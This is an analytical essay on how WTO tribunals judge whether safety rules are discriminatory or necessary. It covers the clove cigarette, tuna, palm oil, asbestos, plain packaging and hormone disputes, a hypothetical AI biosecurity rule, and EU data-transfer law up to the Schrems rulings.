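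The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that clove and menthol cigarettes were alike, but it corrected parts of the panel's reasoning. The panel had found that both had the same use, "to be smoked". The Appellate Body objected that this is also true of cigars and herbs, and it considered more specific uses, such as satisfying an addiction to nicotine and enjoying the taste and smell. According to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban*, the Appellate Body relied on a finding that clove and menthol cigarettes were similar for young people starting to smoke.

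The market shares showed who would bear the cost of the ban:

- Clove cigarettes accounted for about 0.1% of the American market between 2000 and 2009.
- Menthol cigarettes accounted for about 26%.
- American factories produced between 94.3% and 97.4% of all cigarettes sold in the country in those years, and three American brands dominated the menthol market.

In 2007, Americans bought about 360 billion cigarettes, an estimated 94 billion of them menthol. They imported about 470 million clove cigarettes, or one for every 200 menthols. The ban therefore fell mainly on an Indonesian product and exempted a far more popular American one.

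The United States argued for comparing all imports with all like domestic products. It pointed out that Indonesia could still sell ordinary and menthol cigarettes, and that American companies would have to abandon flavoured cigarettes they had recently been developing. The Appellate Body accepted that evidence from before the ban could be relevant. But the other banned flavours had always had a small share of the market, so counting them did little to balance the comparison.

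Menthol and clove both make cigarettes attractive to beginners by masking the harshness of the tobacco. The United States gave two reasons for sparing menthol. A menthol ban could leave millions of addicted smokers with withdrawal symptoms, which would burden the health system, and it could create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that the addictive ingredient is nicotine, which menthol smokers could still get from ordinary cigarettes.

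This answers the worry about withdrawal better than the worry about smuggling. Some people who want menthol may buy it illegally even if something else could satisfy their addiction, and smugglers would have much more to gain from a market of 94 billion cigarettes than from one of 470 million. With better evidence, the smuggling argument might have explained at least a slower timetable for menthol. It would have been a weaker reason for a permanent exemption, because the law was meant to stop young people from starting to smoke.

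The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in April 2012 because of the exemption. It emphasised that countries may restrict flavours to reduce youth smoking, and that the United States could ban clove cigarettes if it did so consistently. The panel had separately rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban on clove cigarettes was stricter than necessary, an issue for the necessity test.

Commentators disagreed about how much the new test had contributed to this result. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, suggests that the decision was probably driven by scepticism about the distinction between clove and menthol cigarettes. Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defends the test and traces it to the treaties' balance between regulation and trade. Both could be right, because a tribunal that has to decide whether a distinction is legitimate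 will need some view of whether it makes sense.

The ruling did not help Indonesia's exporters much. Action on Smoking and Health, an anti-smoking organisation, reports that the United States had until 24 July 2013 to comply, either by banning menthol or by allowing clove. It did neither, and instead published a scientific report on menthol and invited comments on possible regulation. The United States then argued, in the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Executive Summary of the Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2014), that this further research had shown the distinction between clove and menthol to be legitimate, and that it had complied without changing the ban.

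Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate against $42.9 million of trade, although imports of clove cigarettes had peaked at about $16 million in the three years before the ban. It had multiplied its estimated loss to reflect the effect on its wider economy. The United States objected that only lost exports should count, and added that the maker of the Djarum brand had kept up its sales by turning its clove cigarettes into cigars, which the ban did not cover.

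The two governments settled on 3 October 2014, before the arbitrator decided the amount. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding*, Indonesia withdrew its request to retaliate. The United States promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars, to look favourably on a request for tariff preferences on car wiring, and not to bring a case against Indonesia's existing restrictions on mineral exports. The ban and the menthol exemption remained, so the settlement did nothing about the discrimination. A commentary from the Cato Institute concluded that Indonesia had dropped the case "in exchange for nothing", because most of the promises were things the United States already had to do or had little reason to refuse. This may understate the value to Indonesia of avoiding a case over minerals.

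The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, later tried to end the exemption for menthol cigarettes. It proposed a ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025 (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, *Into the Ashtray*, 2025). The proposal attracted 175,000 comments. Form letters against the ban made up 97% of them, and nearly half of those letters shared wording with campaigns by Altria or Reynolds American, according to a study described in The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Reynolds had owned two of the leading menthol brands when Congress wrote the exemption. The letters show how hard menthol producers would fight to keep the exemption, though they don't prove that Reynolds secured it in 2009.

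### Tuna: matching the checks to the risk

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large tuna often swim beneath groups of dolphins. Fishing crews can catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and closing a net around both. The United States allows the sale of tuna caught this way but does not let sellers label it "dolphin-safe". Mexico's fleet relied on the method, and Mexico complained that the labeling rules kept its tuna out of the American market.

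Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, say the measure monitored and enforced a private, voluntary label. The Appellate Body nevertheless treated it as a technical regulation, because sellers had to meet the American conditions to make any claim about dolphin safety.

In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could deny its dolphin-safe label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins. It objected to how the United States treated tuna caught by other methods and in other oceans, where nets and lines can also kill dolphins. Tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific could carry the label only with evidence that no dolphin had been killed or seriously injured. Most tuna from elsewhere qualified if the crew had not deliberately encircled dolphins, even if dolphins had died. The rule was therefore stricter about the harm associated with Mexico's fleet than about similar harm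 associated with its competitors.

After the United States amended the rule in 2013, captains everywhere had to certify that no dolphin had been killed or seriously injured, but independent observers were still required mainly in the eastern tropical Pacific. In 2015, the Appellate Body again found that the rule was not even-handed. *Risk and Regulatory Calibration* (2017) explains that the rule's distinctions were not sufficiently calibrated to the risks that different fishing conditions posed to dolphins.

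A rule calibrated to risk can set different checks for different boats. Suppose nets kill a dolphin in one of every 100 catches in one sea, and in one of every 10,000 in another. A government could reasonably put an observer on every boat in the first sea and trust the captains in the second. It could not defend the difference if the risks were the same, or if it had no procedure for sending observers to the second sea if more dolphins began to die there.

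The United States revised the rule again in 2016, making it easier to impose stricter checks on risky fisheries outside the eastern tropical Pacific. *United States* (Alcover, 2020) divides the conditions for the label into several types, including outright disqualification of some tuna and certification of the rest. The Appellate Body considered how these conditions worked together. It compared the overall risk to dolphins from different fishing methods in different areas, then asked whether differences in the conditions matched differences in risk. In December 2018, it found that they did.

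Mexico thereby lost the right to impose sanctions worth $163.2 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *No Mexican Sanctions on U.S. Exports as WTO Ends Dolphin-Safe Tuna Case* (2018). Mexican tuna still could not carry the dolphin-safe label if the crew had encircled dolphins. The United States had won by tightening the rules for everyone else where the risk justified it. This would have appealed less to a government that wanted only to exclude Mexican tuna, because the extra checks could also burden its own fleet.

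### Palm oil: when the data must be kept up to date

Two recent panels applied the same approach to climate policy. The European Union requires its members to use renewable energy in transport, and biofuel can count towards their targets. But if farmers grow fuel crops on existing fields, other farmers may clear forests to grow the food those fields used to supply. Regulators call this indirect land-use change. The emissions from clearing the land can outweigh what the fuel saves.

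A 2018 EU directive limited how much biofuel from crops with a high risk of indirect land-use change could count toward renewable energy targets, and set a phase-out by 2030. The EU put a crop in this category if, among other conditions, more than 10% of its recent expansion had been onto land storing a lot of carbon. By the EU's data, that share was 45% for palm oil and 8% for soybeans. Only palm oil crossed the threshold, and Indonesia and Malaysia are its leading producers. European farmers grow rapeseed, which competes with palm oil for use in biofuel. Indonesia accused the EU of using climate policy as a pretext, as The Jakarta Post's *RI victory in CPO case at WTO may mean little in practice* (2025) recounts.

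The European Commission (2024) announced the result of Malaysia's case in March 2024. The panel accepted that a government may distinguish between crops by their effect on global emissions, even when the land is abroad. But it found that the EU had breached Article 2.1 in how it administered the distinction. The EU had not reviewed its data in time, and the scheme that let producers have particular batches of palm oil certified as low-risk was flawed.

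The panel in Indonesia's case reached similar conclusions in January 2025. *WTO Supports Indonesia* (Palm Oil Magazine, 2025) emphasised that the late review had breached Article 2.1. In *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025), a trade official told AFP that the panel had found "largely in favour" of the EU. Indonesia's government claimed victory in *Indonesia welcomes WTO's ruling on palm oil biofuel lawsuit against EU* (Jakarta Globe, 2025). The EU also claimed victory, but conceded in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2025) that the framework was compatible with WTO law only "provided certain changes are made".

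The EU won on the main question, whether it could treat palm oil differently for climate reasons. The breaches still mattered because its defence depended on the figures for expansion onto carbon-rich land. If palm growers stopped clearing forests, the share of expansion onto such land could fall from 45% to below 10%, and climate risk would no longer explain the difference in treatment. Unless someone checks the figures, a distinction that began as an honest response to risk can end up protecting rapeseed growers without anyone intending it. The low-risk scheme lets individual producers show that the general figure doesn't apply to them, but only if they can use the scheme in practice.

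### Whether the tests detect motive

None of these rulings depended on proof that officials wanted to protect domestic firms. In the clove case, Indonesia alleged discriminatory intent and argued that the exemption was a political compromise with the American tobacco industry. The Appellate Body found only that the law "operates in a manner that reflects discrimination" against Indonesian cigarettes.

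A simple protectionist motive looks unlikely, because clove cigarettes had 0.1% of the market and removing them would have brought menthol producers almost no new customers. Congress more likely left menthol alone because a ban would have hurt large American companies and millions of American smokers. As in the example of beef and pork, the law could have turned out this way even if nobody in Congress had thought about Indonesia. In the terms used for the four charges, the evidence shows a protectionist effect and suggests capture, but reveals little about intent.

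Tribunals have good reason to look at market shares, exemptions and certification procedures, which are harder to hide than motives. A test of motive would run into the problem of mixed motives. It would also depend on speeches and memos, so it would mostly catch governments that were careless about what they wrote down.

A dispute is also easier to resolve when the tribunal judges the rule instead of the people who wrote it. The United States could rewrite its shrimp guidelines without admitting that they had been meant to favour American shrimpers, and the change helped both the turtles and the exporters. A finding of bad faith would have been harder to accept, and American officials would not have learned from it which part of the guidelines to change.

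An even-handedness test can wrongly fail a sincere rule because the government that wrote it made a political compromise or neglected to update its data. It can also miss a protectionist rule that contains no suspicious exemption. If domestic carmakers already build strong roofs, a government could protect them by applying a needlessly high roof-strength standard to every vehicle. That rule might pass the test, and the exporter would have to rely on the necessity test instead.

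An outsider can still learn something about motive from the result. Suppose 80% of protectionist rules and 40% of sincere ones would fail the test if challenged. An outsider who thought a rule was 30% likely to be protectionist should raise that estimate to 46% if it failed and lower it to about 13% if it passed. These percentages are illustrative, and they assume that the tribunal judged the facts correctly.

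A government's response to losing a case may be better evidence of its motives. After losing the turtle case, the United States accepted other countries' methods of saving turtles, which meant giving up an advantage that a protectionist would have wanted to keep. After the clove cigarette ruling, it kept its whole advantage by leaving menthol cigarettes exempt. But even an administration that sincerely wanted to ban menthol might have been unable to overcome opposition from the companies that benefited from the exemption.

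## How trade tribunals test whether a safety rule is necessary

Under the necessity test, a tribunal considers whether a less trade-restrictive measure would protect people equally well. A rule can therefore fail the test even if it exempts nobody, such as a needlessly high roof standard for every vehicle. The GATT's health exception, Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement and the SPS Agreement each contain a version of the test.

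### Weighing a rule against its alternatives

Suppose that rollovers kill 1,000 people a year, and that the roof rule prevents 800 of those deaths but cuts car imports by 30%. A panel would take four steps:

1. It considers how important the aim is. Saving lives ranks about as high as an aim can.
2. It asks how much the rule contributes to the aim, here 800 lives a year.
3. It looks at how much the rule restricts trade, here by 30% of imports.
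4. It compares the rule with less restrictive alternatives that the government could reasonably have used.

A warning label would cost exporters almost nothing, but it would not count as an alternative if it prevented only 100 deaths. A slightly weaker roof combined with side airbags might also save 800 people while cutting imports by only 10%. If manufacturers can easily obtain the airbags, the government will probably lose the case.

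The panel may not reply that saving 700 lives would have been enough, because a country may choose its own level of protection. Even USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, an account by the side that won that case, grants that this choice is broad. A protectionist could abuse this freedom by setting a target so high that only the preferred rule can reach it. In cases under Article 2.2, tribunals limit this by comparing alternatives with what the rule actually achieves. If a government announces a target of zero deaths but its rule saves 800 people, the tribunal compares alternatives with the 800 lives saved.

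*WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, traces a shift in the meaning of "necessary" through two rulings. South Korea required shops to sell either Korean or imported beef, but let large stores sell both if they displayed them separately. Korea said this prevented fraud. In 2000 the Appellate Body held that a "necessary" measure lies much closer to "indispensable" than to merely "making a contribution", and Korea lost. In 2007 the Appellate Body considered Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones and add to waste piles where mosquitoes breed. The body said that a measure need not be indispensable, but its contribution must be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant". Brazil passed the necessity test but failed the chapeau because it had exempted tyres imported from its South American trading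 partners.

For years it was also unclear which side had to prove what about alternatives to a rule. A government defending a rule sometimes had to show that no better option existed, which is nearly impossible. The Appellate Body eventually required the complainant to propose specific alternatives, as Rangel recounts.

How tribunals weigh these factors remains rather unclear. Some legal scholars complain that tribunals apply their own values when they rank a policy's importance and do not explain how the factors interact. Weighing a rule's benefits against its harm to trade also conflicts somewhat with letting each country choose how much safety it wants. Two health measures survived this test, which suggests that the fourth step largely determines the outcome when a rule is clearly effective.

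### Asbestos: when the alternative leaves people exposed

France banned asbestos in 1997. Canada, a major exporter of chrysotile (white asbestos), argued that France could have relied on "controlled use", in which workers follow safe handling practices and products keep the fibres sealed in. In a submission reproduced by the WTO, Brazil supported Canada and called the ban a "politically motivated measure" that appeased domestic sentiment.

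The Appellate Body upheld the ban in March 2001. According to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, the Appellate Body confirmed that chrysotile is an established carcinogen with no safe threshold and that controlled use was not an effective alternative. Controlled use would have left some builders and home renovators breathing the fibres, so it could not serve France's goal of stopping the spread of asbestos-related disease as well as the ban could.

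Brazil may have been right that public anger moved the French government to act, but the ban protected people whatever the government's motive. The decree also allowed temporary exemptions where no safer substitute for chrysotile existed, so these followed the risk more closely than the American exemption for menthol.

### Plain packaging: when the effect is hard to measure

In 2011 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco. Companies had to sell cigarettes in drab packs without logos, with the brand name in a standard typeface. Several tobacco-exporting countries complained to the WTO. A panel ruled for Australia in June 2018, and the Appellate Body did the same on 9 June 2020. The McCabe Centre, an Australian institute for law and cancer, says this ended almost a decade of litigation.

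Asbestos causes cancer by a well-understood route, whereas tobacco branding harms health indirectly, by encouraging people to smoke. Australia therefore had to show that plainer packs would lead people to smoke less. It had enlarged the health warnings on packs at about the same time, which made it hard to isolate the effect of either change. The panel looked at smoking rates and at whether plain packs made tobacco less appealing and warnings more noticeable. Tobacco Control Laws' *Australia* (2020) quotes the appeal ruling, which confirmed that plain packaging laws "are apt to, and do in fact, contribute" to reducing tobacco use. "Apt to" means that a measure can pass because it is capable of working, even before anyone can measure its full effect.

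The panel also considered what would happen if Australia did nothing. According to the FDA's explanation of the decision, nobody in the case disputed that the health consequences of tobacco were "particularly grave". The complainants proposed four alternatives, including a higher minimum age for buying tobacco and higher taxes. The panel thought neither of these would contribute as much as plain packaging. The Appellate Body found errors in that reasoning but still ruled for Australia. According to a summary by WITA, an American trade policy association, it did so because the complainants had not shown that either alternative would restrict trade less.

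This was hard to show. If plain packs cut cigarette sales by 5%, imports fall by about 5%. A tax that prevents the same amount of smoking also cuts sales by 5%, so it restricts trade about as much. When a product is harmful because people consume it, an equally effective alternative will usually hurt exporters equally. The necessity test constrains governments more for products like cars, where they can reduce deaths without reducing sales.

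### When an international standard decides the case

Exporters and regulators can avoid some of these arguments if an international standard exists. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires countries to base technical regulations on such standards unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, for example because of the country's climate or geography. Under Article 2.5, if a rule pursues a recognised aim such as safety and follows a relevant international standard, tribunals presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to rebut the presumption.

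In a 2002 trade dispute, an international standard counted against a European Union rule. The rule, which dated from 1989, reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found in the Black Sea, the Mediterranean and the North Atlantic. Peru canned a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. Matsushita (2003), in *ECの鰯の表示*, a Japanese commentary on the case, explains that a 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, already covered both species. It reserved the plain name for the European fish but let sellers call the others "X sardines", where X is a qualifying word, provided this did not mislead consumers.

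Peru argued that the EU should have based its rule on this standard. The EU objected, among other things, that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, the Appellate Body held that consensus was not required. It also said Peru had to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate in Europe, and found that Peru had done so. The EU changed its rule the following year.

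Codex standards are voluntary, and governments that let this one pass in 1978 had little reason to expect that an exporter would use it to overturn a regulation. A country that takes safety standards seriously might therefore oppose a weak one even if it does not intend to follow it. The Appellate Body later became more careful about which standards can be used to challenge a regulation. *Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, notes that the Appellate Body rejected a dolphin protection standard that Mexico relied on because not every WTO member could join the organization that set it.

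Australia sought the presumption in Article 2.5 for its plain cigarette packaging rule, citing guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The panel did not accept that the guidelines were a standard for plain packaging, so Australia had to win its case without the presumption.

### Hormones: a sincere ban without the right evidence

The SPS Agreement is stricter than the TBT Agreement. Article 5.1 requires governments to base food safety measures on a risk assessment, which evaluates the potential for harm from what is in the food. The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones failed because it did not meet this requirement, although the Appellate Body rejected the accusation that the ban was disguised protectionism.

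The hormones make cattle grow faster on less feed. American regulators have allowed them since the 1950s, and about two-thirds of American cattle, including 90% of those on feedlots, are given them, according to *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Johnson, 2014), a report for the US Congress. In the 1970s, Europeans read reports of an illegal hormone in French veal and of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents, and many suspected a link. The EU began restricting hormones in 1981, and its ban on six of them took full effect on 1 January 1989. The United States immediately imposed 100% tariffs on about $93 million of European goods a year and kept them in place until 1996.

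That year the United States took the EU to the WTO, and Canada brought a parallel case. A panel ruled against the ban in August 1997. When the WTO Appellate Body reviewed the decision in early 1998, it gave regulators a good deal of freedom over science:

- A risk assessment does not have to put a number on the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum.
- A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation.
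- It may act in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists, especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.
- It may consider dangers outside the laboratory, such as farmers misusing a drug or inspectors failing to catch them.

The EU still lost, because its evidence did not support its ban. The studies of residues in meat had concluded that five of the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies, including some by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, showed that hormones could cause cancer, but they examined hormones in general, not the small amounts left in meat from treated cattle. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada had declined to submit the assessments they knew of, because the data were confidential.

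One of the panel's own experts, George Lucier, put the risk from the added oestrogen at between zero and one in a million. In a population of 100 million, the upper figure would mean 100 people. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because it was not based on his own research on residues in meat. The EU's most promising argument was that farmers would misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that the SPS Agreement lets governments consider such misuse, but found that the EU had never properly assessed it.

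The panel had also found a disguised restriction on trade. It observed that the EU tolerated carbadox, a piglet feed additive that can itself cause cancer. It also noted that European farmers had used hormones less than American farmers before the ban, that EU documents mentioned reducing a beef surplus, and that the EU cared more about the competitiveness of its pork industry. The Appellate Body agreed that the lenient treatment of carbadox was unjustifiable, but called it only indirect proof of disguised protection. It pointed to black-market drug scandals, intense public anxiety, and the need for a common rule in a market where only some member states allowed hormones. The EU had also forbidden its own farmers to use hormones.

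This last fact is good but not conclusive evidence. Farmers who used hormones less lost less from the ban, so it could still have raised their rivals' costs. Johnson reports that many European cattle producers supported the ban partly because they feared cheaper American beef. The ban probably had both supporters who wanted protection from competition and supporters who sincerely worried about safety, and the tribunal had reason to doubt that protectionism explained the law.

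The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply and missed the deadline. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. Arbitrators allowed the United States $116.8 million and Canada 11.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The American government put 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese, truffles, Dijon mustard and other goods whose makers had nothing to do with hormones. It spared British products because the United Kingdom had indicated support for lifting the ban.

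Meanwhile, the EU commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanent, saying it caused cancer. It called the ban on the other five provisional while it looked for more data. The EU then argued that it had complied and that the tariffs should end. The United States replied that the studies contained no new evidence of risk and were still not a risk assessment. In March 2008 a panel largely agreed with the United States on the science. The Appellate Body reversed those findings in October without deciding whether the new ban was lawful, so the ban and the tariffs continued.

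The two sides settled in May 2009. The EU agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef from untreated cattle without a tariff, and later raised the quota to 48,200 tonnes. The United States reduced its tariffs and removed the last of them in May 2011. American exporters shipped about 16,500 tonnes under the new quota in 2010, roughly three times what they had sent under the previous one in 2008. But the ban remained, and some American farm groups were unhappy that the EU had conceded nothing on the science. Argentina, Brazil and other beef exporters complained that the deal discriminated against them.

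Thirteen years of litigation had therefore changed the ban less than the trade consequences of keeping it. A government can lose a WTO case and still keep a rule if its voters care enough about it, especially if the government can compensate the complainant in some other way.

### How often public-interest defences succeed

Rangel counted 48 attempts between 1995 and 2021 to defend a measure under the general exceptions of the GATT and the GATS. Only 2 succeeded.

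| Result | Number of defences |
|---|---|
| Tribunal found the exception irrelevant or inadmissible | 8 |
| Measure did not address the aim that the exception covers | 9 |
| Measure was not "necessary" or not "related to" the aim | 17 |
| Measure failed the chapeau | 12 |
| Success | 2 |

The two successful defences were of American rules on shrimp and tuna, which the United States had rewritten after losing. Both relied on the exception for natural resources, which requires only that a measure be "related to" conservation. By this count, no defence based on health alone has succeeded. Japan's trade ministry, METI, likewise describes the accepted defences as "quite limited" and tells Japanese firms that foreign governments' justifications for restricting trade are likely to fail.

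The success rate depends a good deal on the counting method. Rangel counted only exceptions that a tribunal analysed after finding a breach, and counted each one separately. The asbestos ban is missing because the Appellate Body found that it broke no obligation, though it also agreed that the ban would have met the health exception. Australia's packaging law is also missing, because it satisfied the TBT Agreement without needing an exception. Public Citizen's *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the GATT Article XX* (2015) counted asbestos as its single success. Adding the asbestos case to the newer figures would give 3 successes in 49 attempts, or 6%. Rangel's count ends before the panels on palm oil.

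Many of the 48 defences were for measures that had little to do with safety, such as India's requirement that solar developers buy Indian panels, China's limits on exports of rare earths, and American tariffs on Chinese goods. Tribunals might reject most such defences without being hostile to genuine health rules.

Rangel argues that the low success rate of public-interest defences shows that the system favours commercial interests. But by Public Citizen's own figures, governments defending measures of any kind at the WTO lose about 91% of the time. *Why Do WTO Complaints Fail?* (2014), another blog post, estimates that about 90% of complaints establish at least one violation. Public-interest defences do slightly worse than this, which could reflect the strict tests or the fact that a tribunal reaches an exception only after the government has lost on the main obligation.

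Some of the finer comparisons rest on very few cases. Rangel finds that 40% of measures passed the necessity test before the supposedly more lenient tyre ruling and 35% afterwards. The first figure is two cases out of five, so the drop is almost no evidence of whether the ruling helped. The reasons for failure are more informative. Every measure that failed after the tyre ruling did so because the tribunal doubted how much it contributed to its aim.

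### Why disputes are a poor sample of rules

We cannot infer from litigated cases what share of safety rules would survive a challenge. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 rules, 50 of them unlawful. Foreign governments challenge 18 of the unlawful rules and 2 of the lawful ones, and the tribunal judges all 20 correctly. Complainants then win 90% of their cases, even though 95% of the rules are lawful.

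A case takes years and needs a government willing to pursue it, so bringing one usually makes sense only when the lost exports are large and the legal argument is strong. A regulating government that knows its rule is weak and does not care much about it can change the rule in consultations or earlier, so the dispute never reaches a panel. The disputes that do reach a panel tend to involve rules that a government cannot easily abandon at home, such as the hormone ban. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) found 207 complaints between 1948 and 1989, and warned that dispute settlement was "only the tip" of the whole. By comparison, Lam's study covered more than 50,000 draft measures in 15 years.

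Dispute statistics leave out rules that governments never adopt, which can include good rules as well as bad ones. A health ministry that fears a decade of litigation, for example, may drop a sound proposal. Neither the high rate of losses nor the small number of disputes shows how often this happens.

### Risks that have not yet occurred

Asbestos and tobacco had killed many people before France and Australia acted, but a regulator who wants to prevent a new kind of accident has no past deaths to cite as evidence. The hormone ruling helps somewhat, because it interprets a "potential" for harm as a possibility rather than a probability. However, the danger must be specific enough to assess, so a regulator cannot rely on the purely theoretical uncertainty that remains because science can never prove a substance safe.

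Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement separately allows a government to adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as it relies on the pertinent information available. The government must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU invoked this article for the five hormones in 2003. Johnson notes that some observers read the 2008 appeal ruling as requiring panels to defer more to governments when the evidence does not allow an objective risk assessment.

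Article 5.7 covers only SPS measures, so it would not protect a rule on cars or AI. The TBT Agreement has no equivalent, but it doesn't require a formal risk assessment either. A panel would use the available scientific and technical information to consider the risks of not achieving the rule's aim.

Suppose a country bars the sale of any AI model that has not passed a test for whether it can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and that no attack using a pathogen made with AI help has ever happened. If the TBT Agreement applied, the exporter's government could not win just by showing that there had been no attacks. By analogy with the hormone case, though, general warnings about AI would be weaker evidence than experiments showing that models of this type give useful help. If experts disagreed about the danger, a panel could accept that a government had sided with a respected minority.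 It might hesitate if the minority expected the danger only in the distant future, since the Appellate Body stressed threats that seem imminent.

The rule would also have to contribute to safety, but no attacks have occurred yet, so nobody can measure a reduction. In the tyre ruling, the Appellate Body said that a government could rely on projections, or on reasoning supported by evidence, and it mentioned climate change and disease prevention as areas where results take time to appear. An exporter would then have to propose an alternative that prevented attacks equally well, which is difficult to prove when neither side can estimate how many attacks the rule prevents. This uncertainty would help a sincere regulator defend the rule, but it would also help a protectionist who cited a frightening enough risk.

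A duty to review the evidence reduces that danger only if someone enforces it. The EU's provisional ban on the five hormones was still in force in April 2014, more than ten years after it began, so ranchers who used them would have seen little difference from a permanent ban.

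## Privacy law and the charge of data protectionism

The European Union lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data will have comparable protection there. American firms have borne much of the burden of this rule, and American officials have long suspected that it is partly meant to help European competitors. No trade tribunal has examined that suspicion. But the EU's own judges have twice overruled its executive and struck down arrangements that kept data flowing to the United States. Those rulings are some evidence that the rule is sincerely meant to protect privacy, though weaker evidence than they first appear.

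### How EU law controls data leaving the Union

The EU has restricted exports of personal data since 1995, so that companies cannot escape its privacy rules by moving data elsewhere. The current law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives companies several ways to send data out:

- **Adequacy decisions.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that a country protects data adequately. It considers the country's surveillance laws, the independence of its regulators and the remedies open to individuals. Companies then need no further permission.
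- **Contractual safeguards.** Without an adequacy decision, a company can bind the foreign recipient with standard clauses that the Commission has approved. A multinational can instead adopt binding rules for its whole group, if regulators approve them.
- **Exceptions for particular situations.** A company can send data with a person's explicit consent, or because a contract requires it, as when someone books a hotel abroad.

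National regulators can order a company to stop sending data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under the GDPR, for sending data to the United States. Two years later it fined the Chinese-owned app TikTok €530 million, mostly for transfers to China.

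Suppose two firms store photographs for Austrian customers, one on servers in Vienna and the other in Oregon. Both must follow the GDPR's rules on consent and security, but only the second has to justify transferring the data and pay lawyers to study American surveillance law. An Austrian firm that rented servers in Oregon would face the same costs, so the rule doesn't depend on a firm's nationality. But in practice, the biggest cloud and social media companies serving Europe are American, and they built their systems around moving data between continents. European businesses that use American cloud services are also harmed when a transfer becomes unlawful.

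### Obama's accusation and the European reply

In February 2015 the technology site Re/Code asked President Obama about European investigations into Google and Facebook. He replied that the European response was "sometimes" driven more by commerce than by anything else, and that European providers who couldn't compete were trying to set up roadblocks. He made an exception for countries like Germany, which was very sensitive about privacy because of its history with the Stasi, the East German secret police. The Commission called his remarks "out of line", according to IBTimes UK's *Obama attack on EU treatment of US tech companies*.

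In *The President's Comments on European Privacy Claims*, Cordero (2015), a former US national security lawyer, cited as evidence for the charge a European Parliament committee report on the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The committee wanted to suspend the main arrangement for sending data to the United States. It also wanted to promote European search engines, social networks and cloud services, and to let European companies "exploit the EU privacy competitive advantage".

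Critics of a safety rule rarely find such a plain statement of commercial interest. It shows that some legislators saw a business opportunity in privacy, but people who sincerely feared American surveillance would also have wanted suppliers outside its reach. The report also called for better legal remedies and whistleblower protection, which would do little for European cloud firms.

An analysis by Good Authority, a political science site, argued that the privacy rules had more to do with European discomfort at free services that make money by watching their users. It also noted that Obama had a reason to blame someone else, because he was attending a summit in Silicon Valley that some industry leaders had skipped in anger at NSA spying. Farrell's *European privacy policy is not a cynical anti-competitive plot* added that the investigations into Google and Facebook had started long before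 Snowden's disclosures. The EU adopted the underlying law three years before Google existed, so it can't have designed the law to hold Google back. Officials could still have had commerce in mind when they enforced it later.

The EU's formal reply is that privacy is a fundamental right. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, and requires an independent authority to supervise how organisations use that data. This limits what the Commission can concede in a negotiation, because changing the EU treaties takes the agreement of every member state. But calling privacy a right doesn't show that a particular transfer rule is necessary to protect it, just as calling a rule a health measure doesn't show that it is necessary to protect health.

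### The Schrems rulings

From 2000, American companies could receive European data by signing up to Safe Harbour, a voluntary set of privacy principles that the Commission had declared adequate. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish regulator that these principles didn't protect his data from the NSA. The regulator rejected the complaint because of the Commission's decision, and Schrems went to court.

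In October 2015 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled for Max Schrems and struck down Safe Harbour. Its press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015), explains that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and that the Commission had never checked whether American protection was. Safe Harbour bound companies but not the American authorities, and companies had to disregard it whenever it conflicted with national security. Europeans also had no legal means of seeing or correcting the data that those authorities held. The court supported its analysis with two 2013 documents in which the Commission itself had criticised American access to the data.

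The Commission welcomed the ruling as confirming the approach it was already taking in its talks with Washington, according to EU Reporter's *Safe Harbour*. The talks produced a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. It added an Ombudsperson, an American official to handle complaints about surveillance.

Schrems reformulated his complaint, and in July 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield as well. *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) gives two main reasons. American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and the Ombudsperson was not sufficiently independent and could not bind the intelligence services.

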